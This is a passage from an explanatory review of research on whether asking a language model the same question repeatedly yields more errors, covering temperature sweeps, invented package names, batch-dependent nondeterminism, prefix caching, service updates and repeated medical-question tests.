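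### What temperature changes, and what it leaves

If many invented names are persistent, reducing randomness should remove only some of them. Spracklen and colleagues tested this by varying the temperature from the lowest to the highest value each model allowed. The share of invented packages rose with temperature in all four models. It rose slightly between 0 and 1 for the OpenAI models and steeply between 1 and 2, reaching 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. The open models allowed temperatures up to 5, and at the highest values they invented more packages than they correctly named.

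High temperatures thus add errors, but low ones did not eliminate them. The team also tried excluding unlikely tokens, for example by letting the model choose only among the five most likely, but the rate of invented names rose slightly, by 1.16% on average. It should have fallen if those names came mainly from the chance selection of unlikely tokens. The invented name was probably often the model's most likely answer, so repeating the prompt would tend to produce it again. Comparing the answers would not expose the error, because they would all match.

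Asking the model whether a package name is valid can help more. Three of the four models tested this way recognised their own invented names with more than 75% accuracy. A model can therefore recommend a package and then, when asked, correctly identify it as nonexistent.

The team had each model check its own package names. If it classified any as invalid, it answered again with an instruction to avoid them, up to five times, much as a user might keep asking until satisfied. The share of invented packages fell from 16.14% to 13.04% for DeepSeek 6.7B and from 26.28% to 25.51% for CodeLlama 7B, which tended to classify almost every name as valid. Because the instruction changed between attempts, the procedure did not test repetition alone. It does show that repeated attempts can slightly lower the error rate of the final answer when the model is told which names to avoid.

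Changing the model's weights works better against persistent errors. Retraining DeepSeek on answers without invented packages cut its package hallucination rate from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, in which a model answers coding prompts and the system automatically checks the package names. The system then trains the model to make invented names less likely and valid ones more likely, while keeping the rest of its output close to the original. When a prompt stops producing invented names, the system replaces it with a variation. The method reduced package hallucinations by 88%, including on variations the model had not seen in training, and largely preserved its scores on coding tests.

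## Temperature: what sweeps across settings found

Models still invent many package names at low temperatures, where they stick to their most likely tokens. Temperature normally stays the same while a user repeats a prompt, so it can't make the tenth answer worse than the first, but it determines how much the ten answers differ. Researchers test whether more varied answers are also wrong more often by running the same questions at several temperatures, which they call a sweep.

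### How temperature changes the error rate on one question

Suppose a model gives three possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. Under the softmax formula, changing the temperature to T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Halving the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

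| Temperature | Probabilities of the three answers | Error rate if the likeliest answer is right | Error rate if the second likeliest is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 22% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 53% | 67% |

If a model at temperature 1 gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, halving the temperature cuts the error rate from 40% to 22% when the most likely answer is right, but raises it from 70% to 80% when the second most likely is right. In general, a small cut in temperature lowers the error rate only if the right answer's probability is above a threshold. Starting from a temperature of 1, the threshold is the product of each probability raised to the power of itself, which here is 0.6^0.6 × 0.3^0.3 × 0.1^0.1, or about 0.41.

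A set of questions usually contains some of each kind, and the effects can cancel out. Suppose eleven questions have these probabilities, and the most likely answer is right for four of them and the second most likely is right for the other seven. The expected number of errors is 7 at a temperature of zero, 6.5 at both 0.5 and 1, and about 6.8 at 2. The average hardly changes, even though the model gives the same eleven answers every time at zero and gives its most likely answer less than half the time at 2.

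Temperature can greatly change what a user sees across repeats even if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose a model gives the right answer with 95% probability and a wrong one with 5%. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the error rate to about 0.3%, and the chance of at least one error in ten draws falls from 40% to about 3%. If the 95% answer is the wrong one, the chance of seeing the right answer at least once in ten draws also falls from 40% to about 3%.

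These examples treat each answer as a single token. In longer answers, the temperature applies at every token, so a temperature of zero doesn't always produce the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model asked for a birthday gives June a probability of 55% and March 45%. If it writes June, it gives one day a probability of 60% and another 40%, but if it writes March, it always adds the 9th. The most likely complete answer is 9 March, at 45%, since the more likely June date has a probability of only 33%. At a temperature of zero, however, the model chooses June first and so gives a June date.

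### Thirty-five models at four temperatures

The largest sweep is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), by JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI. Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on questions about documents included in the prompt. He ran them at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs for each configuration. The models processed about 172 billion tokens in total.

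Roig used templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents, so every question had a known answer and a program could score the replies. Some questions asked about things the documents never mentioned, or about a detail that a particular document left out. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, for instance by supplying a specific answer. All 35 models were tested on documents totaling about 32,000 tokens, 26 on about 128,000 and 11 on about 200,000.

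Fabrication rates varied widely between models. On the shortest documents, with each model at its best temperature, the rate ranged from 1.19% for GLM 4.5 to 78% for a small Granite model, with a median of about 25%. On the longest documents, no model's rate was below 10%, and GLM 4.6's rate rose to about 70%, from 7% on the shortest.

Temperature affected accuracy much less than the choice of model did. On the shortest documents, overall accuracy typically differed by about two percentage points between a model's best and worst temperatures, but by more than 70 points between the best and worst models. A few models were more sensitive to temperature, including Llama 3.2 3B, whose accuracy varied by almost nine points.

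Comparing two of Roig's tables gives an estimate of how much choosing the right temperature reduces fabrication. One table gives each model's fabrication rate at the setting with the highest overall accuracy, and the other gives its lowest rate at any setting. On the shortest documents, the difference is under one percentage point for 28 of the 35 models. The largest difference is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B, from 53.0% to 49.5%. These differences partly reflect noise, because Roig chose the best of several results, sometimes from different hardware. One Qwen model had fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6% on two servers of the same type, both at a temperature of zero.

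### Does a temperature of zero increase fabrication?

Roig also counted how often zero was the best of the four temperatures. The count covers 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

| Measure | Zero was best | A higher temperature was best |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Questions about a single document | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Questions combining several documents | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
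| Fabrication (lowest rate) | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

From the last row, Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can "actively increase hallucination rates for the majority of models". The count does not support this, because zero was compared with three other settings. If temperature had no effect and all four results were equally noisy, zero would give the best result in 22 or 23 of the 90 combinations. It did so in 42, while the other three settings averaged 16 each.

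A win for a higher temperature also doesn't mean that higher temperatures were generally better. If a model's fabrication rates were 10.0% at zero, 9.9% at 0.4, 10.5% at 0.7 and 11.0% at 1, this would appear in the table as a win for a higher temperature, even though the model fabricated more at 0.7 and 1 than at zero.

The 42 wins also don't establish that temperature zero reduces fabrication. The 25% benchmark assumes that all four settings are equally likely to come first by chance, and zero may not be. The eight runs at zero produce nearly the same answers, so averaging them removes little of the chance variation in which answer is most probable. The other settings average over more varied answers and may give results close to one another. Zero would then tend to come either first or last. The same would happen if raising the temperature steadily helped some models and steadily harmed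 others. In the extreme case, zero would win half the time without being better on average.

The 42 wins for fabrication are close to half of the 90 combinations. The 54 wins for accuracy are somewhat above half, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time, even if all the combinations were independent. They aren't independent, because they cover only 72 pairings of model and document length, some tested on more than one type of hardware. Counting how often zero came last, or comparing it with each of the other temperatures separately, would be more informative.

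Other researchers could do this with the underlying data. Roig has announced the release of the documents, questions and raw model answers through Kamiwaza's documentation site. If the files preserve the order of the eight runs, they could also show whether later runs contained more errors than earlier ones, which can't be determined from the averages Roig reports.

### Endless loops at low temperatures

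Roig found that temperature had a much clearer effect on a different failure, in which a model starts repeating itself and never finishes its answer. Roig counted every response that reached the maximum length as a loop. Loops were rare on short documents, but some models looped often on long ones, mostly at low temperatures.

| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
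| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

Of the ten cases with the most noticeable effects, eight showed a fall at every step up in temperature. Roig attributes this to the model always choosing the most likely token at temperature zero. If the most likely token after a repeated phrase is the start of the same phrase, the model keeps repeating it, whereas a random choice can break the pattern. Repeating a prompt that gave an endless answer at zero will probably give the same answer again, so the error is persistent even though the model may not have stated anything false.

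In an earlier paper, *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) found that random sampling reduced repetition but increased hallucinations. They tested older models, including Llama 2 and Pythia, and often asked them to continue lists that were longer than the facts allowed, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings. Once a model has listed all five real colours, it can only repeat one, invent one or stop. If randomness keeps it from repeating a colour and it doesn't stop, the next item will be wrong. Questions with a single short answer don't create this trade-off, which may be one reason Roig's results for fabrication were less consistent.

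### The same questions at zero and at one

A paired comparison avoids the problem of picking the best of four settings. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same 1,094 questions at temperatures 0 and 1, with every other setting fixed. The questions concern obscure facts on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The models had to answer from memory and mention both versions if they knew them.

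An answer counted as complete if it gave both versions and nothing incorrect. It counted as failed if it gave neither, or if it included an incorrect one.

| Model | Complete, T = 0 | Complete, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
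| Gemma-4-31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

Pan and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the complete answers. The test uses only the questions where the two temperatures gave different outcomes, and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other by more than chance would explain. They detected no effect of temperature for any of the models, with all p-values at 0.53 or above.

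The test also shows that individual answers changed more than the totals did. Gemma gave 124 complete answers at temperature zero and 129 at temperature one. For a difference of only five to have a p-value of at least 0.53, about 40 or more questions must have switched between complete and incomplete, some in each direction, much as in the eleven-question example.

The share of failed answers is closer to the per-answer error rate, although it includes answers in which a model said it didn't know. Three models failed slightly less often at temperature zero and one slightly more often, by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. Pan and colleagues do not report a statistical test of these differences. Their results make a large effect of temperature unlikely for these models and questions, but an effect of about one point could easily have gone undetected.

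A smaller experiment shows how easily a sweep can appear to support either conclusion. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 25 made-up résumés to suit job advertisements. A program then counted errors, such as software that didn't exist when the person held the job. Without safeguards, the average fell from 2.48 errors per résumé at temperature zero to 2.12 at 0.3 and 1.72 at 0.7, then rose slightly to 1.80 at 1. With safeguards, including instructions not to invent anything, the average rose from 0.12 at zero to 0.24 at 1.

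Neither trend is strong evidence. The first average has a margin of error of 1.5 errors either way, because a few résumés contained many errors and others contained none. The doubling with safeguards was from three errors to six across all 25 résumés. Indukuri and Agrawal also think some of the errors their program counted were harmless rewordings of job titles.

### How often the same wrong answer returns

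If temperature mainly changes how answers are spread, a wrong answer should return less often as the temperature rises, but the right answer won't necessarily replace it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Paradox*, using factual questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B had answered wrongly but confidently at a temperature of zero. They counted an answer as confident if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. They chose 1,000 of these confident errors at random and drew ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

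| Temperature | Mistral: same wrong answer | Mistral: right answer | Qwen: same wrong answer | Qwen: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

Most of these wrong answers recurred at moderate temperatures. When one did not, another wrong answer usually replaced it. At a temperature of 0.7, for instance, Mistral's original error did not recur in 31.6% of cases, but the right answer appeared in only 7.1%.

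Huang and colleagues describe the recurrence figures once as a share of errors and once as a share of repeated answers. The first fits better. If each token has a probability of 95%, a four-token answer should return on about 81% of draws at a temperature of 1, far more often than the 44% in the table. The 44% probably refers to errors that returned on all or most of the ten draws. If so, single draws repeated the original error more often than the table suggests.

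The table also can't show that a higher temperature makes a model more accurate, because it covers only questions that were initially answered wrong. The share of right answers started at 0% and could only stay there or rise, as in the reruns of coding prompts that had already failed.

A related analysis by Huang and colleagues helps explain why the right answer so seldom appears. They ranked every token by how likely it was to be the first in the model's answer. For trivia questions about well-known subjects, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 6 in Mistral and 5 in Qwen. For questions about more obscure subjects, the median ranks were 42 and 16. So when a model doesn't give its most likely wrong answer, several other wrong answers are usually still more likely than the right one.

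When a model puts nearly all its probability on a single wrong answer, raising the temperature moderately still leaves that answer the most common. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant seems to make such errors more common. Across five pairs of models, Huang and colleagues found that the assistant versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the versions without this training.

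### What changes above one

Higher temperatures are riskier because a model's vocabulary contains a very large number of unsuitable tokens, whose combined probability can be significant even though each may be extremely unlikely. For example, at a temperature of 1, the right token might have a probability of 90%, while 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 10% equally, with 0.001% each.

| Temperature | Chance of the right token | Chance of an unsuitable token |
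|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 3% | 97% |

A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root before rescaling. The right token's value rises only from 0.9 to 0.95, but each of the 10,000 unsuitable tokens rises from 0.00001 to about 0.003, so together they outweigh the right one. Real vocabularies don't divide this neatly, and software often excludes unlikely tokens before sampling, which limits the damage. Even so, this explains why errors can increase sharply above 1 after changing little below it. Long answers are especially vulnerable because they involve hundreds of choices, and a bad token stays in the text that the model continues from.

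The Python package tests by Spracklen and colleagues fit this pattern, because the steep increase for OpenAI's models came only above a temperature of 1. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* reports a different result for Rust, a programming language whose packages are called crates. Four models wrote Rust code at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The share of invented crates stayed between 16.2% and 26.1%, with no consistent trend.

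The researchers checked this with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between temperatures with the variation left over after allowing for differences between models. The ratio of the two, F, should be around 1 if temperature has no effect. It was 0.92 (p = 0.49), so the test did not detect an effect of temperature. The differences between models were statistically significant (F = 5.04, p = 0.017). The analysis uses only 20 rates, one for each model at each temperature, so it could have missed a small temperature effect.

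More seriously, the scoring may have counted some correct code as errors. About 45% of the "invented" crates were real parts of Rust's standard library, such as thread, that the researchers say the models had referred to incorrectly. But a Rust program that has imported the standard thread module can correctly write thread::spawn, and the researchers' software extracts names that appear before a double colon.

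Five of the ten most frequent names also look like extraction mistakes: trefcell, tu32, ttcplistener, thashset and tpoll. Each is an ordinary Rust type with a stray t in front. Scoring mistakes like these would occur at every temperature and could hide a change in the number of crates the models really invented.

The researchers also tested one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder, at temperatures up to 5. The open models in the Python tests had done very badly at such temperatures, but Qwen's hallucination rate stayed between 20.65% and 21.10%. The software may have allowed only the most likely tokens, which could explain why the rate barely changed. The researchers suggest instead that models have seen too little Rust code for temperature to matter much. Either way, the result is weak evidence that high temperatures are safe.

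### When the setting is unavailable

Users can't set the temperature on some current models, such as the two Claude Opus versions mentioned earlier, so they can't lower it to make the answers to a repeated prompt more uniform.

Published tests increasingly use the default temperature too. In *PerfArena*, Rua, Mersha and colleagues (2026) compared the speed of programs written by 13 recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They ran 11 of the models at their default temperature and two, Grok 4.6 and GLM 5.3 Flash, at zero. The providers may have restricted the setting, but the researchers may also have chosen to use the defaults, so this doesn't show that all 11 services fix the temperature.

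Pan and colleagues list a temperature of zero for the commercial models in their main test, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, while Rua and colleagues ran the same three models at their defaults. A service that rejects an unsupported temperature makes the problem obvious, but if a service accepted the request and ignored the setting, researchers would record answers at the default as answers at zero. Pan and colleagues' comparison of temperatures 0 and 1 is less exposed to this risk because it used open models, which researchers can run on their own machines.

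## The same questions asked on different days and servers

Most people use chatbots through a website, with settings they can't see, and may return to a question hours or days later. Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026), in *AI in respiratory care*, tested whether the answers change over a week. They wrote 90 questions from the 2025 international guidelines on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, and asked six chatbots all of them every day from 4 to 10 December 2025, opening a new session for each question.

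Sixty of the questions were closed (yes/no or multiple choice), and a wrong answer to one of these is a domain error. The other 30 asked for an explanation, which the team graded as high, moderate or low quality. On the seven days, ChatGPT-5 answered 57, 58, 55, 57, 58, 56 and 54 of the 60 closed questions correctly. The team found no significant difference between days for any of the six chatbots.

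| Day | ChatGPT-5, right answers out of 60 | All six chatbots, wrong answers out of 360 | All six, low-quality explanations out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 23 | 10 |
| 2 | 58 | 19 | 4 |
| 3 | 55 | 21 | 2 |
| 4 | 57 | 21 | 1 |
| 5 | 58 | 22 | 1 |
| 6 | 56 | 21 | 0 |
| 7 | 54 | 28 | 0 |

The test for ChatGPT-5 (p = 0.665) could easily have missed a steady decline, because it checks whether the days differ but ignores their order. If accuracy had fallen evenly from 95% on the first day to 85% on the seventh, the test would have missed it about two times in three. A straight line fitted to ChatGPT-5's counts falls by 3.6 percentage points over the week, with a 95% range from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 10.

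The six chatbots' combined error rate rose by about 1.2 points over the week. Pooling them narrows the 95% range, which runs from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 4. A large general increase in errors over seven daily repeats is therefore unlikely, but an increase of two or three points is possible.

The explanations seem to have improved. Ten of the 18 low-quality ones came on the first day and none on the last two, which would very rarely happen by chance. The team tested each chatbot separately, and the numbers for each are too small to show this pattern. Five of the six chatbots gave at least one low-quality explanation on the first day. It seems more likely that the grading became more lenient than that five separate services improved in the same week, but the published counts can't show which happened.

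The daily totals for the closed questions also vary less than they would if errors were independent, probably because each chatbot kept missing many of the same questions and those repeated errors made up much of each day's total. The p-values for the six chatbots range from 0.615 to 0.981. If every question had been equally difficult, all six would exceed 0.6 less than 1% of the time.

### An exam taken five times

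Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, recorded changes to individual answers as well as to totals. They gave three models 335 multiple-choice questions five times over three months, with a new chat for each question. They collected the answers between August and December 2023, so the models are old.

| Attempt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
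|---|---|---|---|
| First | 208 | 272 | 173 |
| Second | 201 | 274 | 171 |
| Third | 205 | 274 | 180 |
| Fourth | 202 | 269 | 173 |
| Fifth | 206 | 270 | 176 |

GPT-4's score stayed between 269 and 274, but the model gave the same answer all five times to only 265 of the 335 questions. Between the fourth and fifth attempts it changed 32 answers, but its score rose by only one because 12 answers went from wrong to right and 11 from right to wrong. The other nine went from one wrong answer to another.

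Totals can stay stable in this way because they change only by the difference between gains and losses. If 23 answers switch between right and wrong, and each switch is equally likely to go either way, the total will typically change by about five answers, or 1.5% of the exam.

The risk to an individual user of asking again depends on whether the first answer was right. Of the 269 questions that GPT-4 answered correctly on the fourth attempt, it got 4% wrong on the fifth. Of the 66 it answered incorrectly on the fourth, it got 18% right on the fifth. Nearly as many answers changed in one direction as in the other only because GPT-4 had four times as many right answers as wrong ones on the fourth attempt.

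The rate of these switches also gives an estimate of how much the questions differed in difficulty. On average, about 8% of questions switched between right and wrong from one attempt to the next. If GPT-4 had been 81% likely to get each question right, about 31% would have switched. The intraclass correlation is therefore about 0.75, which means that roughly three quarters of the variance in correctness came from differences between questions.

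The exam is a more sensitive test than the week of ChatGPT-5 answers because most of its questions were stable. A straight line fitted to GPT-4's five scores falls by 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% range from a rise of about 1.6 points to a fall of about 3.7. As in the lung study, later repetitions also came on later dates, so an update to GPT-4 during those months could have hidden a small effect of repetition or mimicked one.

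### Why answers change at a temperature of zero

Random sampling can explain many of GPT-4's changed answers, but answers can also change at a temperature of zero. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained why in September 2025 on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*.

The explanation begins with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

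A model's token scores come from very long sums. Graphics processors (GPUs) split each sum into blocks, add up the blocks in parallel and combine the results. According to a summary of the post on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the unpredictable order in which the parallel parts finish is not the main reason answers vary, although many engineers believed it was. A GPU that performs the same matrix multiplication twice normally gets exactly the same result.

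The main cause is that a provider processes many users' requests together in a batch. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up the sums differently depending on the size of the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch is larger when more people are using the service, so the same prompt can have its numbers added in a different order each time, which slightly changes the scores of the possible next tokens. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the difference can change which one comes first, and with it the rest of the answer.

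He and colleagues sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. Chugh recounts in *Batch-Invariant Kernels* that all 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in Queens, New York, and eight placed it in New York City. Both are correct, so getting different answers doesn't imply that any of them is wrong.

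The team then rewrote the kernels to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch, a property called batch invariance. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds on a test that took 26 with the standard software. According to the post, as quoted by Willison (2025), the problem also affects services running on other kinds of processor, because their loads change too.

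Providers have had little reason to accept the delay. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for reproducible output forced the whole batch through slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this is why developers mostly use reproducible modes for debugging and verification. The widely used serving program vLLM has such a mode, but operators have to turn it on (*Batch Invariance*, vLLM documentation).

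Newer methods slow the model down less. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a standard shape so that most of the fast kernels can stay in use. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few settings that depend on the batch. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing reproducible modes. If providers adopt such methods, repeating a prompt at a temperature of zero could give the same answer every time, even when that answer is wrong.

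### Why rounding does not favour later errors

Rounding can change an answer only where the model gives its top two tokens nearly equal probability. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured this on a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It compared two ways of doing the same calculation that differ only in rounding, and recorded how often the chosen token changed.

| How many times likelier the first choice was than the second | Tokens compared | Tokens that changed |
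|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.1 | 42 | 19 (45%) |
| 1.1 to 1.35 | 90 | 22 (24%) |
| 1.35 to 2.7 | 246 | 20 (8%) |
| 2.7 to 20 | 629 | 4 (0.6%) |
| More than 20 | 8,038 | 0 |

If the two leading tokens are a right and a wrong answer with nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can switch the output from either one to the other. Rounding would make errors more frequent with repetition only if it favoured wrong tokens more at the tenth request than at the first. But the batch depends on what other people are doing, not on how often one user has asked. Someone who starts early in the morning and continues into busier hours may share larger batches later, but there is no known reason why larger batches should favour wrong answers.

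A model can still score higher or lower on a given test depending on the set-up it runs on. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version can alter answers and affect accuracy. The problem is greatest in reasoning models, because they write long chains of intermediate steps through which an early difference can spread. Roig's two servers, which gave different fabrication rates for one model at a temperature of zero, may be another example. Such differences come from the set-up rather than from repeating the prompt.

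### When the server reuses earlier calculations

Prefix caching is one way that sending a prompt can change how a server handles the next copy. Many servers store intermediate calculations from the first copy and reuse them if the second arrives soon enough. The stored numbers can differ from recalculated ones in their last digits, so the second answer may differ from the first even at a temperature of zero.

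*Same Request, Different Answer* isolated this effect by sending requests one at a time, which removes any influence from other users. It ran 80 multi-step tasks twice in each of ten configurations with caching off, and the second run matched the first in all 277,280 tokens. This is direct evidence that repeating a prompt has no effect of its own when nothing carries over and nothing else changes.

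Depending on the configuration, 36% to 91% of the tasks went differently with caching on than with it off. Each task involved about ten requests, so an early change could affect everything after it.

To test whether caching affected accuracy, the researchers asked each of a set of school mathematics problems four times, twice with stored results and twice without. The two answers with stored results always matched each other, as did the two without. In an uncompressed model, caching changed the wording of 3.5% of answers and never changed whether one was correct. In compressed models, it changed 41.5% to 48% of answers, but few of these changes affected whether the answer was correct. Out of 1,300 comparisons, 13 answers were right only with caching and seven were right only without it. Accuracy was 0.46 percentage points higher with caching, with a 95% range from 0.15 points lower to 1.15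 points higher.

These results indicate that caching has little or no harmful effect on repeated answers, at least for these models and problems. Any such effect would appear mainly at the second request, when the server first has something to reuse, and would not keep growing up to the tenth.

The paper cites an earlier study by Chodavarapu and Xu that reported a systematic effect of caching on accuracy, and a bug report in which accuracy fell from about 78% to 60% when caching interacted with another part of the software. The paper suggests that the earlier study's results may differ from its own because that study used other models and questions and didn't check whether each method reproduced its own answers. The bug report shows that faulty software can reduce accuracy more than ordinary rounding does. The paper's tests used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on a single consumer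 GPU, so they don't show what happens on large commercial services.

The server's history can affect the output even when a user's prompts are identical. The researchers tested a program with a second cache that stores whole conversations, including unrelated ones. When they ran the same 80 tasks twice, one task came out differently with this cache off, compared with 31 with it on. Restoring the caches to the same state before each request removed the variation. On a shared server, the relevant history would include other people's requests.

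### When the service changes

Rounding and server load don't consistently make answers better or worse, but a new version of a model can make many answers worse at once. In the best-known case, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy on questions about prime numbers fell sharply between March and June 2023.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score 0%, even if neither could tell primes from other numbers. They argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from one habit to the other. Chen and colleagues also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version had begun putting formatting marks around its code, and the test ran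 each reply as written, so correct programs could fail.

The criticism concerns what the model could do. Users who asked about a prime number were still more likely to get a wrong answer in June than in March. In an experiment on repetition, however, a scoring rule that depends on format can make a harmless change of style look like a rise in errors. *Same Request, Different Answer* had the same problem. Its first scoring program marked 13% to 37% of the uncached answers wrong because of their format alone, which roughly quadrupled the number of answers that seemed to switch between right and wrong.

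A service can also get worse without a new model. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that three faults in its systems had degraded some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. One fault sent requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, affecting 16% of them in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users would have seen poor answers repeatedly while others saw none. An affected user could reasonably have blamed repeating the prompt.

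Users often can't check whether a service has changed. Two of the six chatbots in the lung study, Grok and Manus, displayed no version number. Even a name such as "GPT-5" doesn't show whether the provider has changed the instructions, software or model behind it.

With open models, researchers can hold the weights fixed and measure the effects of time and servers alone. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) had seven models rate humans and AI systems from 1 to 7 on qualities such as creativity and reliability. The first round, in June 2026, used a service run by NVIDIA. By the end of August, NVIDIA had withdrawn all seven models, so Tian downloaded the official weights, checked the files and ran the same prompts in September on a different type of GPU.

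The average rating for each prompt differed by a mean of 0.35 points between June and September. These averages correlated at 0.90 between the two months, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the correlation ranged from 0.63 for Mixtral to 0.98 for a Qwen model. Tian detected no change in how the models rated humans relative to AI systems on any of the eight qualities, but points out that failing to detect a change in seven models doesn't prove there was none.

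Rewording the question had a larger effect. The gaps between human and AI ratings correlated at 0.89 across the three months and the change of servers, but at only 0.53 on average between different wordings of the same question. Rephrasing a prompt on a retry may therefore change the answer more than a new server would. The ratings have no right answers, so Tian's results measure stability, not errors. Still, they suggest that a collapse like GPT-4's on prime numbers is unlikely when the weights stay the same.

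### Account memory and stored answers

When a service adds remembered details to a prompt, the text the model receives can change between attempts, even if the user opens a new chat. Fixing the random seed does not help if that text has changed. Hydari and Iqbal recommend saving the full text the model received, including anything from memory or a search.

Memory could create a real repetition effect. If a service stores a wrong answer from the first attempt and supplies it to the model on the second, the model may repeat the error when it otherwise would not have. Memory could also help, for instance if the service stored the user's correction of the first answer.

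Published tests don't always rule this out. Abdessater, Touma Sawaya and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, asked ChatGPT 16 questions about a rare condition that affects men's sexual health, then asked them again a few days later. They used new chats but left the account's memory at its default setting. The number of answers that specialists graded as correct and comprehensive rose from seven to ten, and the number containing incorrect information fell from one to none.

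That is the opposite of what people who complain about repetition would expect, but memory is only one possible reason. With 16 questions, ordinary variation could easily produce the same change. The three specialists also agreed only modestly on the grades, so some of the improvement may have come from inconsistent grading.

Stored answers cause the opposite problem, because a tester may count copies of one saved answer as separate draws. The tester can detect this in long answers when the temperature is above zero. If a model writes 200 tokens and gives each one a probability of 90%, the chance that a second draw repeats the whole answer word for word is 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion. An exact repeat would therefore suggest a stored answer or a reused random seed. This check doesn't work for one-word answers, because independent draws will often match.

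## Librarians who asked chatbots four times for more articles

People who repeat a request in the same conversation often want something new, such as more articles on a topic. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) describes how 13 health sciences librarians in Massachusetts tested such requests on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals. They collected the answers in August and September 2024, so the models are old.

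The librarians first asked for peer-reviewed articles on teach-back for patients leaving hospital. In teach-back, patients explain their care instructions in their own words. Each librarian then sent the request up to three more times in the same conversation, adding only the word "additional". They did the same with a separate request about diets low in bacteria. The librarians looked up every citation in PubMed (a free database of medical research), in the journal and on the web. They counted a citation as real if it had only minor errors, and as invented if they found no matching source.

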